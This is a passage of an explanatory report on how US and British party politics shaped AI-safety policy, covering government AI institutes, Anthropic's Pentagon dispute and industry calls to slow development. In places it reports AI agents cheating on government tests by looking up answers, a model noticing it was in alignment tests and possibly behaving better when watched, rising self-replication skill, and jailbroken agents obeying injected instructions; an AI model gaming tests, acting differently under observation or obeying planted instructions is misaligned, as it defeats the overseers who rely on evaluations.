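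The academics who made the argument have mostly kept to it. In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna treat predictions of doom as another form of hype. The change has come from left-wing politicians and, judging by YouGov's figures, from liberal voters.

Bernie Sanders, the independent senator who sits with the Democrats, is the clearest example. In October 2025, the Democratic staff of his Senate committee published a report warning that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within a decade. In September 2026, he and Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Superintelligence usually means AI that far surpasses humans at almost everything. The bill would ban it and systems with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial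 Intelligence.

Sanders could take this position while keeping the left's older complaints. If a few rich companies are exploiting workers and concentrating power, the possibility that they will also lose control of their products is one more reason to restrain them. This bill would regulate the companies far more severely than a law against discrimination would, although critics who called extinction risk a distraction had assumed that fear of it would help the companies avoid regulation.

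Congress had not passed the bill by early December. The libertarian magazine *Reason* argued in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the bill would outlaw systems people already use. The magazine also reported that Casar wanted the next Congress to prioritize a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI. In a December speech, reported in *Newsweek*, Sanders called AI a "national emergency" and repeated his call for a pause and a ban.

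### Allies on the right

Steve Bannon and Josh Hawley reached similar conclusions from different starting points. Both distrust large technology companies and present AI as a project of a rich elite, so, like Sanders, they can treat loss of control as part of a larger complaint about who holds power. In September 2025, Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal proposed that the Department of Energy test advanced AI systems before release, including for loss-of-control scenarios.

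A month later, Bannon signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The Future of Life Institute, which had also organised the 2023 letter, collected the signatures. Other signatories included the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

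Kahan and colleagues recommended messengers from varied backgrounds for climate change, and this list comes close to that. A reader can't easily tell from the names which party the statement belongs to. But Bannon and Rice risked very little by signing it, because it leaves out who would enforce the ban, what the penalties would be and what to do about China, which are the questions that divide people in the polls.

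The Sanders and Casar bill answers some of those questions, and it looks more partisan as a result. Its two main sponsors are on the left, and it would create a federal department. Jacobson and colleagues' framework predicts that both features will provoke Republicans, even those who agree that superintelligence is dangerous. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill has a sponsor from each party and relies on an existing department, so it is less likely to provoke them. A narrow ban on AI that improves itself could also attract Republicans if a Republican sponsored it, though the objection about China would remain.

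### Trump's statements on AI risk

Republican voters have received mixed cues from Trump. In a Fox Business interview in February 2024, he called AI "maybe the most dangerous thing out there", although he was talking mainly about faked videos. On September 14, 2026, according to the Associated Press, he called the fear that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", a word he had used about climate change for years.

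Within two weeks of Trump's remark, two polls found unusually wide party gaps. In the first, by YouGov, 45% of independents called AI's risks very serious, closer to the 53% of Democrats who did than to the 29% of Republicans. This pattern would be expected if Trump had reassured his own supporters. But neither poll has an earlier version with the same wording, so Republicans may have been less worried all along. The remark also cannot explain why liberals had become much more worried about extinction than in 2023, unless they were reacting against Trump.

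He soon softened his position. On October 4, he announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, the *Washington Examiner* reported. In early November, around the midterm elections, he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. Bloomberg reported that on November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation".

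Trump thus went from denying the risk to disputing how much the country should give up to reduce it, which is roughly where his voters were in the Politico poll. Republicans can now support federal testing or alignment research without contradicting him. The change may not last, since his November remarks came only about two months after the "hoax" remark. A supporter who heard only the earlier remark would have been told that the danger was invented.

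## Government AI institutes in the United States and Britain

People who oppose slowing AI down can still support testing it. In 2023, the Biden administration created the AI Safety Institute to do this testing within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency responsible for measurement standards. The Trump administration kept the office but has renamed it twice. Britain's Labour government removed "safety" from its institute's name in February 2025. A new name is weak evidence that an institute's work has changed, so it helps to compare what each government told its institute to test for with what the institute then tested.

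### The AI Safety Institute under Biden

Biden's 2023 executive order on AI singled out powerful models that could help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks, or that could evade human control through deception. A few days later, the Commerce Department announced the U.S. AI Safety Institute and promised standards for testing models and authenticating AI-generated content.

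In October 2024, a national security memorandum made the US AI Safety Institute the government's main point of contact for AI developers. It also directed the institute to lead voluntary, unclassified tests for risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and "system autonomy", meaning what a model can do without human direction.

NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes deals from August 2024 that gave the institute access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release. Later that year, NIST announced that the American and British institutes had begun testing models together. They tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 for skill in biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development, but not for discrimination.

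The institute's work on discrimination took place mainly in its consortium, a group of companies, universities and other organisations that advised on how to measure AI. The consortium's membership agreement encouraged researchers to help find and fix models that treated people differently by race, gender, age or wealth. Even under Biden, the institute's own testers spent their time on national security, while work on fairness depended largely on outside volunteers.

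### The March 2025 research agreement

In March 2025, WIRED reported that NIST had sent consortium members a new version of their agreement. It no longer listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness" among the skills NIST wanted from members. NIST also dropped the passage on discriminatory models and the requests for tools to label AI-made content and trace its origin. NIST instead asked members to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". One working group was to develop tests that would expand America's global position in AI.

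The new wording has a clear political history. In their 2024 platform, quoted in The National, Republicans promised AI development "rooted in free speech and human flourishing". Trump's January 2025 order on AI used the phrases "human flourishing" and "economic competitiveness", and within weeks both were in a document for scientists. The link between the party's language and the research mandate is unusually direct, and no finding about AI in those weeks would explain the change.

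The new wording's effect on research is much harder to establish. The agreement set out what members could contribute but did not pay them for it, so a university could keep studying fairness with other money. According to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*, NIST had not released any records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which projects, if any, the new wording ended.

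### From AI Safety Institute to CAISI

For a while it looked as if the institute would close. In February 2025, *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency* (Meyer, 2025) described reports that the administration was about to fire as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. The cuts would target probationary employees, who included most of the institute's staff because it was so new. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, had already announced her departure.

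The institute survived, but on June 3 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and complained that "censorship and regulations" had been "used under the guise of national security". Its duties, as listed in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), changed less than that remark suggests. CAISI is still industry's "primary point of contact" in the government and still leads unclassified evaluations, and both roles closely follow Biden's 2024 memorandum. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy advocacy group, called the change a continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name" (MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*).

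The 2024 memorandum listed cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and system autonomy as risks. CAISI's 2025 mandate is to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", a list that omits system autonomy. The table compares the two periods, including the consortium's agreement.

| Subject | Under Biden | Since 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons | Named | Named |
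| Models that act alone or evade human control | Named | Not named |
| Discrimination | In the consortium's agreement | Removed |
| Labelling and tracing AI-made content | Named | Removed |
| Ideological bias | Not named | In the consortium's agreement |
| Backdoors and foreign influence in rivals' AI | Not named | Named |
| Resisting foreign regulation of American technology | Not named | Named |

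The omission of autonomy matters more for alignment research than the omission of fairness. The word "demonstrable" could exclude a danger that testers have so far seen only in artificial experiments, but "such as" leaves the list open, and CAISI has addressed risks that are not on it. In December 2025 it described how AI agents had cheated on CAISI's tests, for instance by finding the answers online. In January 2026 it asked for advice on securing agents, and its examples of threats included models that pursue misaligned objectives without an attacker's help.

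The Trump administration also explicitly asked for some alignment research. Its July 2025 AI Action Plan recommended a programme, which the Pentagon's research agency would run with CAISI's help, to study how models work internally and how to keep them under control. The plan presents this research as a way to make AI reliable enough for defence and other high-stakes uses. An alignment researcher could do nearly the same work whether it is labelled "reliability" or "AI safety".

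### The risk management framework

In its *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to identifying and reducing the harms of AI.

One of those deletions was unnecessary because the framework doesn't specifically mention misinformation or disinformation, as Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology pointed out in *Trump's Plan for AI*. The instruction makes more sense for a supplement on generative AI that NIST published in 2024, which lists 12 risks, including false information, harmful bias and environmental impacts. Whoever wrote the instruction may have had the supplement in mind or just listed topics associated with Democrats.

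The effect of deleting DEI from NIST's framework depends on how broadly officials define the term. The framework recommends a diverse workforce for managing AI risks, and NIST could cut that sentence without affecting any test. But the framework also lists fairness, "with harmful bias managed", as one of seven features of trustworthy AI. If officials apply the broad definition of DEI in Trump's "woke AI" order, they could remove that feature too, and companies that follow the framework would have less reason to test for discrimination.

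NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a web page about the agency's AI work that NIST has since retitled, still listed the framework at the end of September 2026, along with a proposed supplement on "trustworthy AI" in critical infrastructure. The framework and some of its vocabulary were therefore still in place more than a year after the Action Plan, though the listing doesn't show whether NIST has edited the text.

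### The consortium's six task groups

On May 29, 2026, NIST dropped "safety" from the consortium's name, invited new members and announced a focus on measurement, innovation and adoption. The consortium had grown from about 200 organisations to more than 280. NIST lists six task groups:

- **Testing standards:** writes early drafts of standards for checking whether an AI system meets its requirements and suits its purpose.
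- **Annotation for AI risks and validity:** builds a tool kit for assessing the risks and impacts of AI.
- **Evaluation and measurement methods:** identifies gaps and open questions in the science of testing AI.
- **Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL):** looks for ways to deal with misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack.
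- **Documentation cards:** designs templates for describing data, models and tests.
- **Chemical and biological security:** restarts a group from the original consortium.

BENGAL can be reconciled with what the administration has said about bias and misinformation, because it aims to let intelligence analysts use language models with confidence. Its partner is IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. An analyst needs to know when a model is repeating something false. That problem is different from false posts on social media, which the National Science Foundation stopped paying people to study, and from a hiring program that rejects Black applicants.

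Most of the other groups could have existed under Biden. The original consortium also worked on evaluation and risk management, and a good template or a better measurement method could still help someone test a model for discrimination. One clear loss is the original working group on synthetic content (text, images and video made by AI), which none of the six new groups replaces.

Some members of Congress want to restore that work. In June 2026, the Republican-led House science committee approved a bill directing NIST to support research and standards for determining the origin of digital content. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) does not list the bill among the few that drew opposition. The executive branch had removed the topic from a research agreement in 2025, but it could still win Republican votes in 2026, perhaps because people associate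 "origin" with censorship less than they do "misinformation".

### What CAISI has tested

The Action Plan told CAISI to study whether leading Chinese models repeat the Chinese Communist Party's talking points and apply its censorship. In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, using American models from OpenAI and Anthropic for comparison.

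Most of the evaluation concerned performance and security. With a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards), DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions an attacker had inserted into their task.

In the political part of the evaluation, DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did. This test for ideological bias avoids a difficulty OpenAI and Anthropic had when they measured slant, because Democrats and Republicans can agree on which claims by a foreign government are propaganda. To test American models for domestic slant in the same way, federal officials would have to list misleading Democratic or Republican claims, which would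 be far more contentious. The evaluation did not measure whether the American models leaned left or right.

CAISI's mandate includes promoting American dominance in AI standards, so it had an interest in the result. That is a reason for others to repeat the tests, although the difference in resistance to jailbreaks is too large to be explained by how CAISI presented the results.

Other work has continued with little sign of party influence. A taskforce on national security testing began with six departments and agencies in November 2024 and had grown to more than 10 by May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a separate NIST programme that uses exclusive data to grade models' performance in selected areas.

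In October 2026, Scale AI published DualChem, the first benchmark from its partnership with CAISI. It has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or harmful ends. The best of roughly 30 models answered about 67% correctly. Models usually answered even the questions they had flagged as potentially dangerous, and they did not become more cautious as the risk rose relative to the benefit. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), a Scale executive said that the government chose chemistry when the company asked which area of national security to start with.

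Scale could publish its own results, but CAISI had by then stopped publishing. In June, Hsiao (2026) reported in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* that the administration had told CAISI to stop releasing reports on what leading models can do. In August, members of Congress began asking why. The order is weak evidence of partisan sorting because, unlike the grant cancellations, it did not single out a politically awkward topic. But it makes any later change harder to detect, since outsiders can no longer compare what CAISI tests from one year to the next. It also deprives alignment researchers of measurements they could have used.

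### Money, staff and the White House

A change of party in the White House changed the American institute's name and instructions but did not change its funding much. Congress provided up to $10 million for CAISI in fiscal year 2026, the same ceiling it had set for the AI Safety Institute in 2024. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts that at about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, which would make the British figure around $80 million.

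Many members of Congress from both parties think the US AI institute should have more funding. In June 2026, the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill to write the institute into law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, with $20 million a year until 2032. The bill's Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, said that was too little and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment until the committee had a better idea of the cost. He also proposed and withdrew an amendment to lift a cap on how many technical experts the center could hire. OpenAI has also asked for more funding for the center.

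The US institute has had more trouble keeping a director than keeping its budget. In April 2026, the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026). The head of NIST has since also served as acting director.

On September 29, Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). CAISI soon changed its name for the second time, becoming the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). People who warn of catastrophe use the same term, but the order gives it a much more positive official meaning.

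Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, his intelligence director. Its other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Its aims, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), are to keep America ahead in AI, protect Americans' interests, and consult companies, consumers and religious groups. The announcement does not mention any particular failure mode. Judging only by his job title, Clayton seems more likely to ask about cyberattacks and China than about hiring discrimination.

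The White House is becoming more closely involved with the US government's AI testing center. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. By November, the White House had asked the center's leaders to report informally to one of its offices, according to two anonymous former officials quoted by ABC News. Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others think that closer ties to Trump could bring the center more attention and money.

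The arrangement means the center's priorities could now change quickly, without a vote or even a new written mandate. A Democratic president could use the same channel to bring back tests for discrimination. Obernolte's bill would protect the center from abolition, but a president could still change its priorities.

### Britain's change from safety to security

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set up Britain's AI Safety Institute in November 2023. Its founding document listed four areas to test: abilities that could help criminals or terrorists, effects on society (including biased outputs), the security of AI systems, and loss of control.

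Labour won power in July 2024 and left Britain's AI Safety Institute as it was until February 2025, when it renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as priorities and created a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office. It said the institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech". Meyer describes the excluded subjects as societal issues such as bias and the spread of disinformation. The government's term for disinformation, "freedom of speech", is the one an American conservative would use.

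Days earlier, at a summit in Paris, US Vice President JD Vance had called for less regulation of AI, and neither the US nor Britain had signed the summit's declaration on responsible development. The timing makes it plausible that Labour wanted to please Washington. But Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said that the institute's work would not change, and its work since then has mostly been consistent with that.

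### What Britain has funded and published since

In July 2025, the institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on keeping advanced AI systems under control and making them behave as intended. Researchers could apply for up to £1 million each. The fund's backers included Canada's AI safety institute, Amazon's cloud computing business, Anthropic and several charities. By February 2026, the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and 60 projects in eight countries had been selected. The fund supports work on failures such as deception and loss of control, which were not on the list of priorities announced with the institute's new name.

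The institute also kept studying loss of control. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that models' success rate on simplified tests of the skills needed to copy themselves to other computers had risen from about 5% to 60% in two years. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) described the institute's tests of an early version of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment test. A model may behave better when it suspects it is being tested.

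Research on misleading political content continued. Months after the institute had supposedly given up the subject, Hackenburg and colleagues, several of them at the institute, published *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). They had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 models, and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

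The exclusion seems to have held only for discrimination. The institute has produced nothing on that subject as prominent as its work on persuasion or control. Biased AI is still covered by Britain's equality law and overseen by its data protection regulator, but neither is mainly meant for testing new models.

### Human control as a British government priority

Labour Prime Minister Andy Burnham has since raised concerns about loss of control. On November 30, 2026, he called on countries to agree that people must always stay in control of AI, and warned that it could soon begin improving itself without human direction. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. *Business Quarter* reported in December that Burnham wanted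 international principles in place before a British AI law. A parliamentary committee had requested such a law in September.

The speech commits Britain to very little so far. But in it a centre-left government firmly backs a concern that Sunak, a Conservative, had made the theme of the first AI safety summit three years earlier, so the concern doesn't seem to be tied to either British party.

### Whether the security framing needs a partisan divide

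Partisan sorting among British voters or politicians can't easily explain the British institute's new name. Labour is the party more likely to worry about discrimination, yet Labour told the institute not to focus on it, and no change of government prompted the decision. A security framing can therefore spread to a country whose parties have not divided over AI.

Britain's move away from bias may still have been a result of the partisan divide in America. If Labour was trying to stay on good terms with a Republican administration, Republican views on bias influenced a British institute without first changing British public opinion. Canada and Japan weaken this explanation a little, since both are close American allies and both kept "safety" in their institutes' names when Britain dropped it. A simpler possibility is that research on weapons and cyberattacks is easier to justify to a finance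 ministry than research on fairness, whichever party is in power.

Both institutes kept testing for weapons and cyberattacks and said less about discrimination, so American party politics was not needed to produce either outcome. Only the American government added "ideological bias" to its institute's mandate, removed the labelling of AI-made content and ordered tests for Chinese propaganda, and these changes match Republican complaints and priorities most closely. Partisanship therefore probably explains a modest part of the changes to the American mandate. It probably explains very little of the funding, since Congress gave the institute about the same small budget under both presidents.

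## AI companies under partisan pressure

Unlike a government institute, whose instructions a new president can rewrite, a private company can refuse what the government asks of it. Anthropic did so in February 2026, and its dispute with the Trump administration has since reached two federal courts. OpenAI agrees with Anthropic on many AI policy questions but has had a much easier relationship with the White House. Comparing the two companies helps distinguish changes in what AI developers say from changes in what they do.

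### Sacks's accusation and Anthropic's reply

In October 2025, Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, published an essay that called AI "a real and mysterious creature" and urged developers to listen to people's concerns (quoted in 404 Media). David Sacks, then Donald Trump's AI adviser, responded that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Sacks meant that the company was frightening people into supporting rules that would burden smaller competitors. He also held it mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy".

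According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, Clark called the attack "perplexing" because the company agreed with the administration in many areas. A week after the attack, Anthropic's chief executive made the same case in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025), listing a $200 million agreement with the Pentagon, a deal to offer Claude to federal agencies for $1, and former Trump officials on the company's advisory council. He also defended Claude's political neutrality, citing a study by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank.

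Amodei admitted to one disagreement, over a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate had rejected 99 to 1. Anthropic had also supported SB 53, a California law that makes the largest developers publish their safety protocols. The law exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption.

The exemption addresses the complaint about startups well. It doesn't fully address the charge of self-interest, since Anthropic already published its protocols and the law would cost it less than it would cost a large rival that had not. Anthropic could still sincerely believe in the law.

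### The refusal on surveillance and weapons

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion, reports that Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. On February 24, Hegseth met Amodei and gave him three days to accept the new language. Amodei refused on February 26.

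In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) objects to mass surveillance on principle. The government can already buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. His objection to fully autonomous weapons is that current models are too unreliable to choose and attack targets without a person involved. He accepts that such weapons might one day be vital to national defence and says Anthropic has offered to help make them more reliable.

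Only Amodei's objection to weapons has much to do with alignment research. Research could in principle remove that objection, because better methods for making a model behave as its operator intends would make it safer to put in a weapon. Those methods would also make a model better at surveillance.

On February 27, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and called the company a "radical left, woke company". That night, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording, but said the contract ruled out mass domestic surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. After a public backlash, its chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the rushed deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy", and the company negotiated tighter language on surveillance.

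The Pentagon thus accepted limits from OpenAI that were fairly close to those it had rejected from Anthropic. One difference is that OpenAI tied its limits to existing law and policy, whereas Amodei thought the law had not caught up with what AI could do. The companies' relations with the White House may also have mattered. At a dinner there in September 2025, Altman had thanked Trump for being "pro-business" and "pro-innovation" (The White House, *President Trump, Tech Leaders Unite to Power American AI Dominance*, 2025).

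### The courts

On March 3, Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a "supply chain risk", a label that Amodei said the government had never before applied to an American company. Three days later, the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that the label covered only work done directly under Pentagon contracts, but Hegseth had also barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

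Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic had to challenge the designations in two courts. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin struck down one designation, ruling that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. As Weinger (2026) reports in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, Lin noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic, which made little sense if officials feared sabotage. She also blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

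On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, rejected the retaliation claim and took seriously Hegseth's fear of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations (Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)). Trump had appointed both judges in the majority, but the dissenter, Karen Henderson, was also a Republican appointee.

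The two rulings are compatible. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems, including those its contractors run, but the rest of the government and the contractors' other business are open to Anthropic. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the court to agree because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

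If Katsas's reasoning stands, it could affect research. Alignment researchers generally want a model to be able to refuse harmful requests, but under the majority's view, that ability can count against a supplier when the customer is the military. A company that wants defence contracts would have a reason to do useful research on making refusals predictable, but also a reason to publish less about when its models refuse.

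### Anthropic's return to favour

Relations between Anthropic and the government worsened in June, when the government placed export controls on the company's most advanced models and the company took Mythos and Fable offline. Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington to repair its relationship with the White House, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flies Staff To Washington To Patch Up White House Dispute* (2026). Asked on June 19 whether Anthropic was still a threat to national security, Trump said, "Well, not now, but a week ago, maybe" (Burg, *Trump Says He No Longer Views Anthropic as National Security Threat*, 2026).

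By September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was saying that Anthropic had "done what we asked" and was "back on the right side". *Lutnick* (Curi, 2026) credits Tom Brown, another of Anthropic's founders, with much of the work of repairing relations with the administration. Brown also praised a post in which Trump defended data centers and said they "produce a ton of jobs".

Some people in Washington still saw the company as partisan. Constantin (2026) reports in *Let's go and let's win* that Amodei's opponents sent the White House a document describing his "deep Democratic ties" before he had dinner with Trump on September 27. The document's author is unknown.

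The quick changes suggest that the administration's view of Anthropic depended at least partly on whether the company cooperated and who spoke for it. Kahn (2026), in *At the heart of Anthropic's clashes with the U.S. government*, also traces the conflict to Amodei's decision not to behave as companies now usually do in Trump's Washington. OpenAI's experience supports this too. In May, the White House reportedly cleared OpenAI to support state AI rules (SiliconANGLE, 2026), though Anthropic's support for such rules had provoked Sacks seven months earlier. Sacks had left his post by then, so the change may also reflect who was advising Trump.

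### What voters thought

The Axios Harris poll of May 2026, which gives highly visible companies a reputation score, found a wider partisan gap for OpenAI than for Anthropic. Trump's attacks on Anthropic had given Republican voters a very clear cue, so if a company that one party attacks becomes the other's favourite, Democrats should have rated Anthropic far higher than Republicans did.

| Company | Party gap in 2024 | Party gap in 2026 | Overall rank in 2026 |
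|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1 point, higher among Republicans | 12 points, higher among Republicans | 68th |
| Anthropic | Not included | 1 point | 15th |

Axios reports that the gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta and X. Democrats seem to have come to dislike AI companies in general after Trump embraced the industry, and OpenAI is probably the best known of these companies.

Anthropic's small gap could mean that few people had followed its dispute, or that two partisan reactions cancelled out. Suppose Democrats rate every AI company 12 points lower than Republicans do because they associate the industry with Trump, but add 11 points for a company that defied him. The gap would be 1 point, even though party affected the score twice. Anthropic was new to the poll in 2026, according to the Washington Times, so there is no earlier score to help choose between these explanations. Comparing people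 who had heard of the dispute with people who had not would be more useful.

Voters divided when YouGov asked in March 2026 whether AI companies should be able to restrict how the military uses their tools.

| View | All adults | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies should be able to restrict use | 44% | 64% | 24% | +40 |
| The military should be able to use the tools any way it wants | 25% | 10% | 47% | −37 |

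These are some of the widest party gaps on any AI question, but the dispute may not have created them. In 2021, Democratic state legislators were already 36 points more likely than Republican ones to think the risks of autonomous weapons outweighed the benefits. The parties have long differed about military power, and many people could answer YouGov's question based only on their views about that. They could also agree with Anthropic about weapons without caring much about the company.

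### How the companies' language changed

Amodei's two main statements during the dispute avoid some of the words Anthropic is best known for. The table counts terms in the body of each statement, excluding titles.

| Term | October 2025, reply to Sacks | February 2026, refusal to the Pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| "Safety" | 1 | 0 |
| "Safeguards" | 0 | 4 |
| "Security" | 1 | 5 |
| "Fairness" | 0 | 0 |
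| America's lead or leadership in AI | 4 | 1 |

The word "safety" appears only in the description of California's law. In July 2023, by contrast, Amodei told a Senate subcommittee that bias and fairness were among the immediate risks of AI, along with misinformation and privacy. He also asked the government to secure the supply of AI chips so that the United States could keep its lead. He was therefore already making the argument about American leadership in 2023, but it later became much more prominent.

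Companies describe themselves differently in different settings, so two statements to the Senate make a better comparison. In the earlier one, Anthropic introduced itself as an AI safety and research company that builds "reliable, interpretable, and steerable" systems. In December 2025, its head of national security kept those three adjectives but called the company "a leading frontier AI model developer" (Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*). One witness's opening lines are a small sample, and this sort of language is to be expected at a hearing about China.

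OpenAI moved further. In May 2023, Altman suggested to the Senate that a new agency should license powerful models. In March 2025, the company promoted "American-led AI built on democratic principles" in its submission for Trump's AI Action Plan and asked for relief from state laws. Two months later, Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". Some of this shift began under Biden, when Altman wrote in a July 2024 *Washington Post* article that the choice was between AI led by the United States and AI led by authoritarian governments.

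Trump's return to office probably accelerated a change that competition with China had begun. Fairness is the exception, because competition with China gives companies no reason to stop mentioning it.

### The calls for a slowdown

In 2026, the companies' language shifted in a direction the administration did not want. Amodei had argued in a January essay that substantially slowing AI was untenable because authoritarian countries would carry on. On June 4, Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily pause AI development (Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic would not pause alone, arguing that doing so would only change which company was ahead.

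In July, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition for Washington to support an international system that could slow AI development (Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026)). Semafor reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the petition, while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg complained that the discussion was "so filled with doom".

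The warnings became much blunter in September. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, then quit and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with much of what Coxon said. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026)).

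On September 12, Amodei called for a global slowdown in AI development so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". He warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind quickly agreed that development should slow down (Isaac, 2026, *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*).

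The administration had already rejected a pause. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "We can't pause because the Chinese won't pause", and Trump said he was for "Let's go and let's win". The reaction in Congress was less partisan. The Democratic senator Chris Murphy accused the companies of racing to build "a death machine", and Ted Cruz, a Republican who usually stresses competition with China, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said guardrails were needed (Axios' *Behind the Curtain*).

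A wish to please the White House can't explain Amodei's essay, which he published less than two weeks after Lutnick's praise, while the Pentagon case was still in court. The companies' positions don't follow party lines either. In May, Musk and Zuckerberg helped Sacks persuade Trump to shelve an executive order on oversight of powerful models (Semafor). OpenAI and Anthropic had both favoured the order's voluntary system for vetting models, according to Fortune (2026). By September, Musk agreed with both companies about the pace of development.

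### Whether practice changed too

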